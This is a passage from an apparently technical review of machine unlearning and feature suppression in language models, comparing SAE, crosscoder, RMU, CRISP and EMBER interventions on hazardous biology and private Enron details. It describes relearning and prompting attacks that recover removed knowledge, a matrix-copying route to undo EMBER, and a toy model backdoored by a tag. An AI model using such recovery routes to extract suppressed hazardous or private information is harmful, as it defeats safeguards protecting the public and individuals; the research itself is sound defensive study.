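It can also make a wider intervention look weaker. In one example, an 18-layer model completes "The National Digital Analytics Group (N" with "DAG". Its features for the word "Analytics" act mainly through later features, in layers 13 onwards, that promote the acronym. As the researchers extended the patched range upwards from layer 1, the effect of suppressing the "Analytics" features levelled off before layer 13, then shrank because the range now included the later features, which could no longer change in response to the suppression.

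A second method, iterative patching, lets a change to one feature affect later layers inside the range. After changing the feature, the researchers recompute the later CLT features from the altered state, then put the resulting state back into the model at the end of the range. This includes knock-on effects, but only those the CLT predicts, and errors can build up because the CLT repeatedly encodes and decodes the state.

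With either method, a drop in the answer's score doesn't show that the suppressed features hold the fact. The same model completes "Michael Jordan plays the sport of" with "basketball". One group of features responds to the words "plays" and "sport" and promotes sports in general. Another responds to Jordan's name and promotes basketball. Suppressing either group greatly lowered the score of "basketball" but had much less effect on the other group. An engineer could therefore hide the answer by suppressing the general sports features, but the model would still connect Jordan with basketball.

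One small experiment compared three ways of ablating crosscoder features in a 33-million-parameter model. The model writes children's stories but switches to a repeated hostile phrase when the prompt contains a certain tag. The crosscoder covered five points in the residual stream. The first method subtracted the feature at one of these points, and the second subtracted it at all five. The third used gradient descent to find small changes at all five points that switched the feature off. The score was the original model's loss on the text generated with each method, measured without the tag in view. Ordinary stories have a loss of about 1.5, so a score near that means the tag had lost its effect.

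Acting on every layer had no visible advantage over choosing one layer well. For a feature that detects the tag, the best loss was 2.1 at a single point, 2.1 at all five points and 2.2 with gradient descent. For a second feature, the best losses were 2.2, 2.3 and 2.1. These differences are too small to rank the methods with only 20 prompts. Gradient descent needed the least tuning. Subtracting exactly what the crosscoder attributed to the feature was not enough at a single point. It worked best to subtract 2 times that amount for the first feature and between 4 and 32 times for the second, depending on the layer.

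The Anthropic researchers often had to overshoot too, setting features to negative multiples of their normal values. They suspect that their features capture only part of the model's mechanisms. *Language Defaults Before Content* (2026) similarly points out that changing an SAE's features can't affect whatever part of the state the SAE fails to reconstruct. If the Madrid signal is 1.0 and the SAE captures 0.8 of it, setting the feature to zero leaves 0.2, so the engineer has to set the feature to −0.2 to cancel the rest.

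### One feature at one layer

Farrell, Lau and Conmy (2024) met this problem in *Applying Sparse Autoencoders to Unlearn Knowledge in Language Models*, when they tried to suppress knowledge of hazardous biology in two small Gemma models. They used only those questions from WMDP, a benchmark of hazardous knowledge, that a model answered correctly in all 24 orders of the four options. For the 18-layer Gemma-2B, this left 172 of 1,273 questions.

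In a case study, researchers changed one feature at layer 9 that was active on text about evolution and natural selection, then asked the model a question about antibiotic resistance in bats. With the feature set to zero, the model still gave the right answer with a probability above 0.99. That probability began to fall when they set the feature to between −10 and −15. At around −20, the model gave a wrong answer with a probability above 0.99. The feature's highest normal activation on this kind of text was about 11, so the researchers had to push it almost twice as far in the negative direction to get that wrong answer.

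A model that had only lost the knowledge should have little confidence in any option. This model became highly confident in a wrong answer, which suggests that the intervention was steering it toward that answer. Farrell and colleagues raise the possibilities of destroying the old information and of replacing it, but leave open which is easier or more desirable.

They also tested whether the direction of the push mattered. Whenever one of the chosen biology features was active, they pushed a randomly selected feature instead. This worked much less well in Gemma-2-2B, so the biology directions contributed to the effect. In the older Gemma-2B, random directions worked just as well. The SAE may have mainly detected the topic in that model, with any large disturbance then enough to spoil the answer.

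Suppressing 10 features at layer 3 gave the best results on Gemma-2-2B. For a similar drop on the biology questions, this lowered scores on unrelated multiple-choice questions more than RMU did, though it raised the loss on web text less. *SAEs Can Improve Unlearning* (2025) reports better results from suppressing features only on inputs that a classifier flags. This is more precise, but it still acts on activations and, as Farrell and colleagues say of their own method, leaves the original knowledge in the weights. Such a method can protect a model that people reach only through a company's servers, but not one they can download.

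Experiments on languages show most clearly that suppressing what a model produces can leave its knowledge intact. *Causal Language Control in Multilingual Transformers via Sparse Feature Steering*, from 2025, changed one SAE feature at one layer of two Gemma models and made them write in a chosen language with up to 90% success. In *Sparse Autoencoder Feature Unlearning is Shallow*, a 2026 study of Gemma 3, suppressing a single French feature stopped the model from producing French but did not reduce its comprehension of French or its score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge.

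In this study, prompts were enough to show that the model still had the knowledge. If the study had only asked the model to write French, the suppression would have looked successful. The result doesn't show that every SAE intervention is this shallow, because producing and understanding a language may rely on different features, while recalling and recognising a fact may share more of them.

### Every layer, with the weights unchanged

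Concept scrubbing, a technique from 2023, reaches every layer. It uses a formula called LEACE, which changes a layer's states as little as possible while ensuring that no linear classifier can detect a chosen concept in them. If x is the state and z is the label for the concept, such as whether a word is a noun, the condition is

Cov(x, z) = 0.

Every dimension of the state must be uncorrelated with the label. The engineer works upwards through the model and fits each layer's correction to the states left by the earlier corrections. This avoids the double counting in the Madrid example. Once the correction at layer 5 has removed the signal, layers 6 and 7 have nothing to amplify, and their corrections have nothing to subtract.

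Concept scrubbing is about as broad as an intervention can be, but it isn't permanent, because its corrections are separate from the weights. Someone with the weights could leave the corrections out, so a relearning test would have little to measure. The guarantee also covers only linear classifiers, and an MLP can respond to patterns that no linear classifier detects.

### Suppressing features by changing the weights

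RMU usually changes weights in only three layers. According to *Unlearning via RMU is mostly shallow*, part of its effect comes from disrupting the residual stream on hazardous topics, and part comes from a deeper change that leaves some knowledge inaccessible even without the disruption. Farrell and colleagues saw another sign of disruption in Gemma-2B, which chose option A for 62% of the questions after RMU, compared with 25% before.

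*CRISP* (Ashuach, Arad and colleagues, 2026) combines changes to the weights with SAE features from many layers. It first compares two sets of text, such as abstracts about advanced virology and abstracts about general biology. At each chosen layer, it finds the features that are active on many more tokens of the first set than of the second, then keeps those whose total activation is at least three times as high on the first set as on the second.

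Next, CRISP trains small additions to the weights to lower these features' activations on the hazardous text. Two further loss terms keep the model's states close to the original model's on harmless text and on a few sentences that mention the hazardous field harmlessly. The finished model runs without an SAE.

The table gives accuracy on two sets of multiple-choice questions. The harmless questions come from school and college biology.

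| Model and method | Hazardous biology | Harmless biology |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, original | 68.3% | 76.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, RMU | 34.5% | 67.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, CRISP | 30.9% | 74.1% |
| Gemma-2-2B, original | 55.3% | 55.3% |
| Gemma-2-2B, RMU | 27.8% | 48.8% |
| Gemma-2-2B, CRISP | 29.7% | 54.5% |

CRISP kept much more of the harmless knowledge for about the same amount of forgetting, but it is harder to tell how much the number of layers contributed. The researchers tried 200 combinations of settings for each method, and CRISP's included a narrower and a wider set of layers. On Llama, the best settings used features from 13 layers (every second one from 4 to 28) for biology and 8 layers for cybersecurity. On Gemma, they used 6 layers for both subjects. The wider set was therefore among the best settings in only one of four cases. This is weak evidence because other settings varied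 at the same time, and the search didn't test CRISP on just one layer.

CRISP also changes fewer layers than it monitors, training weights only in layers 3 to 9 even when the features it suppresses extend to layer 28. Those later features become less active because the early layers pass on less of what activates them. The weights from layer 10 upwards keep whatever they stored before.

Ashuach and colleagues tested the result with questions and generated text. They say that its resistance to adversarial extraction is an open question and that some information may persist in distributed form. Wang and colleagues, who also used SAE features to guide changes to the weights, describe their method as robust against adversarial prompts, which is a weaker result than robustness against further training.

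### Relearning, and the layer that was left out

Suslik, Shafran and Geva (2026), in *Don't Forget Your Embeddings*, ran relearning tests on CRISP and RMU. They removed 18 concepts, such as Harry Potter, the Second World War and cannabis, one at a time from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Gemma-2-2B-it. They then trained each model briefly on a few paragraphs about the removed concept and asked it multiple-choice questions.

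CRISP, which suppresses features at many layers, did not remove knowledge more durably than RMU, which scrambles the activations at one. After relearning, accuracy on Llama was 76% with CRISP and 70% with RMU, not far below the original 84.4%. On Gemma, it was 55% with CRISP and 56% with RMU. Both methods mostly train early MLP layers, and the researchers suspected that such methods fail partly because they leave the embeddings unchanged.

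A token's embedding already carries some knowledge before the first layer processes it. The embeddings of "Hogwarts" and "wand", for example, probably have something in common. The researchers' method, EMBER, looks for such shared directions. It takes the embeddings of all the tokens that appear in 300 sentences about the concept and 300 unrelated ones, and approximates each embedding e as

e ≈ y₁z₁ + y₂z₂ + … + yₖzₖ,

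where the directions z are the same for every token and the coefficients y differ. Each direction may have nonzero coefficients for only 1% of the tokens, so it has to stand for something that a small group of tokens shares. EMBER keeps the directions that are much stronger in tokens found only in the sentences about the concept, and a language model checks that the tokens fit the concept. It then subtracts those terms:

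e ← e − δ Σ yᵢzᵢ.

Setting δ = 1 removes exactly what the approximation attributes to the concept, but a larger δ often worked better. The method changed at most 174 of Llama's tokens, or 0.14% of its vocabulary.

The researchers added EMBER to RMU, CRISP and a third method, SNMF. SNMF finds directions in MLP activations and removes them from the MLP weights across layers. The table shows accuracy on questions about the removed concept, where random guessing would get 25% right.

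| Method | Llama, after removal | Llama, after relearning | Gemma, after removal | Gemma, after relearning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RMU | 22.8% | 70% | 43.4% | 56% |
| RMU and EMBER | 22.2% | 47% | 29.9% | 47% |
| CRISP | 36.9% | 76% | 32.9% | 55% |
| CRISP and EMBER | 26.9% | 52% | 29.2% | 42% |
| SNMF and EMBER | 29.1% | 35% | 37.7% | about 44% |

In the first two rows for Llama, RMU reduced accuracy to about the level of guessing with or without EMBER, so there was no difference on the ordinary test. After relearning, the versions with and without EMBER differed by 23 points.

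EMBER also reduced side effects in these tests. Accuracy on questions about neighbouring topics, such as other fantasy novels when the target was Harry Potter, was 8 to 11 points higher on Gemma and 1 to 4 points higher on Llama than with the same methods alone. One possible reason is that editing the embeddings removes part of the knowledge, so the MLP edits can be less aggressive. Gemma could still describe Prince Harry after Harry Potter was removed. But some tokens that belong mainly to one concept became hard to use elsewhere. After Valentine's Day was removed, for example, Llama began a list of romantic films and got stuck in a loop.

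The results also depended on the type of question. After RMU, Gemma answered only 7.3% of questions correctly in its own words but 43.4% in multiple choice. As with French, the model lost much more of its ability to produce the answer than to pick it from a list. Adding EMBER lowered the multiple-choice score to 29.9% but raised the score for answers in its own words to 12.0%.

### Has EMBER deleted more, or blocked another route?

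The relearning text was about the removed concept, so a model could learn some of the answers from it for the first time. Deeb and Roger avoided this by testing only facts unrelated to those in the retraining. The problem affects every row of the table, so the comparison between methods still holds, but the 35% doesn't measure how much old knowledge was left.

A control experiment also raises doubts about whether EMBER works only by deleting stored information. On Llama, EMBER alone lowered accuracy from 84.4% to 45.8%. Replacing the embeddings of the same tokens with the average over the whole vocabulary lowered it only to 69.6%. That replacement removes everything specific to each token, including whatever its embedding stored about the concept. If EMBER worked only by removing stored information, the replacement should have lowered accuracy at least as much.

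One explanation is that EMBER often subtracts more than the concept's full share. Suppose the Harry Potter direction contributes 0.5 to the embedding of "Hogwarts". With δ = 2, the edited embedding has −0.5 along that direction, so it points away from Harry Potter. Later layers may then respond as they did to Farrell and colleagues' negative features, and move towards a wrong answer. The researchers instead take the same control as evidence that an edit needs the right direction as well as the right tokens. Both explanations could be true, and running the control with δ fixed at 1 would help to separate them.

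The embedding is also where a fact's subject enters the model. In causal tracing, Meng and colleagues added noise to the subject's embeddings, and the model stopped giving the right answer although its MLPs were unchanged. EMBER disturbs embeddings in a similar way, but permanently and much more selectively. Suslik and colleagues expect that editing English tokens would not suppress a concept when someone asks about it in another language. If so, at least some of the knowledge in later layers survives the edit and can still be reached through other tokens.

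Gemma has a more direct weakness because it uses the same matrix for embedding and unembedding. EMBER edits only the embedding copy, since even small changes to the unembedding copy badly damaged the model's text. Someone with the weights could undo the edit by copying the unembedding matrix over the edited one. Most newer models have separate matrices, which rules out this attack.

EMBER's results still count against relying on MLP layers alone. Editing fewer than 200 embeddings increased durability more than CRISP did by acting on features at many layers. The parts of a model that a method leaves untouched may matter more than the number of layers it covers.

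### What persists in the later layers

In *PrivUn*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) looked for surviving knowledge at the other end of the network. They fine-tuned the 28-layer Llama-3.2-3B on news articles and on emails from the energy company Enron, which contain private details such as email addresses. They then applied 19 unlearning methods to some of those details and tried to recover them by asking the model directly, by putting examples in the prompt, and by fine-tuning the model on 50 examples.

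The table shows the share of private details that the methods recovered when they had access to 20% of them. For the three unlearned models, the figures cover the details that unlearning was meant to remove.

| Model | Direct question | Examples in the prompt | Fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 14.5% | 29.9% | 60.6% |
| Gradient ascent | 0.5% | 0.5% | 54.3% |
| Preference for "I don't know" (DPO) | 0.0% | 30.6% | 66.0% |
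| RMU | 0.0% | 0.0% | 18.3% |
| Never trained on the emails | 0.0% | 5.0% | 13.1% |

Gradient ascent appears almost perfect in the first two tests and close to useless in the third. The last row shows how much an attacker can recover without any stored knowledge, perhaps because many work addresses can be guessed from a person's name. Compared with that baseline, RMU removed most of what could be removed. It also badly damaged the model's other abilities, lowering its score on questions about the news articles from 27.4 to 8.4. The comparison is rough because some models received ten passes of fine-tuning and others three.

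The methods also hid details they had not been applied to. After a version of gradient ascent, fine-tuning recovered 53.1% of the details targeted for unlearning and 53.3% of the rest. If unlearning had deleted individual addresses, the others should have been easier to recover. The near-identical figures fit better with a general drop in the model's tendency to give out this kind of detail, which further training reverses.

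To find which layers unlearning changed, Chen and colleagues compared each layer's states before and after unlearning, using a similarity score that is 1 when the two sets of states have the same structure. Most methods changed only the final layers. With NPO, which treats the unwanted answers as negative examples, similarity stayed above 0.98 until layer 24 and then dropped sharply. With RMU, it fell to 0.83 at layer 20. They conclude that private information persists in the hidden layers that methods other than RMU leave unchanged.

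The fine-tuning results make that plausible, but the similarity scores alone can't show it. A layer's states may stay the same because the layer never held the private details. The score also summarises a whole layer, so a single address could disappear from the layer's states without noticeably changing the score.

### Varying the number of layers

Chen and colleagues also tried acting on more layers deliberately. Their method pulls the model's states back towards those of the base model from before the training on emails. If h(l) is the state at layer l, the loss is

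Σ α(l) ‖h(l) − h_base(l)‖²,

summed from a chosen starting layer to the last one, with a weight α(l) for each layer. Starting earlier means constraining more layers. The table gives the share of details that fine-tuning recovered afterwards.

| Layers constrained | Details used in unlearning | Other private details |
|---|---|---|
| 16 to the last | 47.8% | 47.8% |
| 20 to the last | 34.1% | 30.4% |
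| 24 to the last | 49.1% | 48.2% |

Constraining more layers helped up to a point. Constraining layers from 20 onwards worked much better than starting at 24, but starting at 16, which covered the most layers, lost nearly all of that gain. The states changed at first, but in later layers they moved back towards those of the model that knew the details. The version that started at layer 20 also kept a news score of 27.7, far above RMU's.

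This is the most direct comparison so far of acting on more or fewer layers, and it suggests that the choice of layers matters more than their number. Fang and colleagues picked layers by causal effect and likewise found that shifting a range of four layers could make unlearning fail. Acting on more layers also risks more damage. In one case, writing one new fact into six layers of GPT-J changed its answers about most similar subjects.

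The comparison covers only three starting points in one small model. That model learned the private details in fine-tuning, which may make them easier to remove than knowledge from pretraining. The method also needs a copy of the model from before it learned the details, and developers usually don't have one for anything learned in pretraining.

### A removal guided by a crosscoder

No published study appears to use a crosscoder or a CLT to choose a change to the weights and then test the result by relearning. CRISP comes closest, but it uses a separate SAE for each layer. Its lists for Llama include a feature for shingles at layers 20, 22 and 24. The SAEs can't show whether the model computes this feature once and carries it forward or computes it three times, so an engineer wouldn't know how many sources to edit.

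A crosscoder could group the three entries into one feature, but researchers would still have to block what one layer passes to the next to find out which layers compute it. They could then edit the weights at each source they found. For comparison, they could make two other edits of the same size, one guided by separate SAEs and one spread over randomly chosen layers, and run Deeb and Roger's relearning test on each edited model. If fewer of the held-out facts returned after the crosscoder's edit than after the other two, the crosscoder's description of the feature across layers would have helped to remove knowledge as well as display it.
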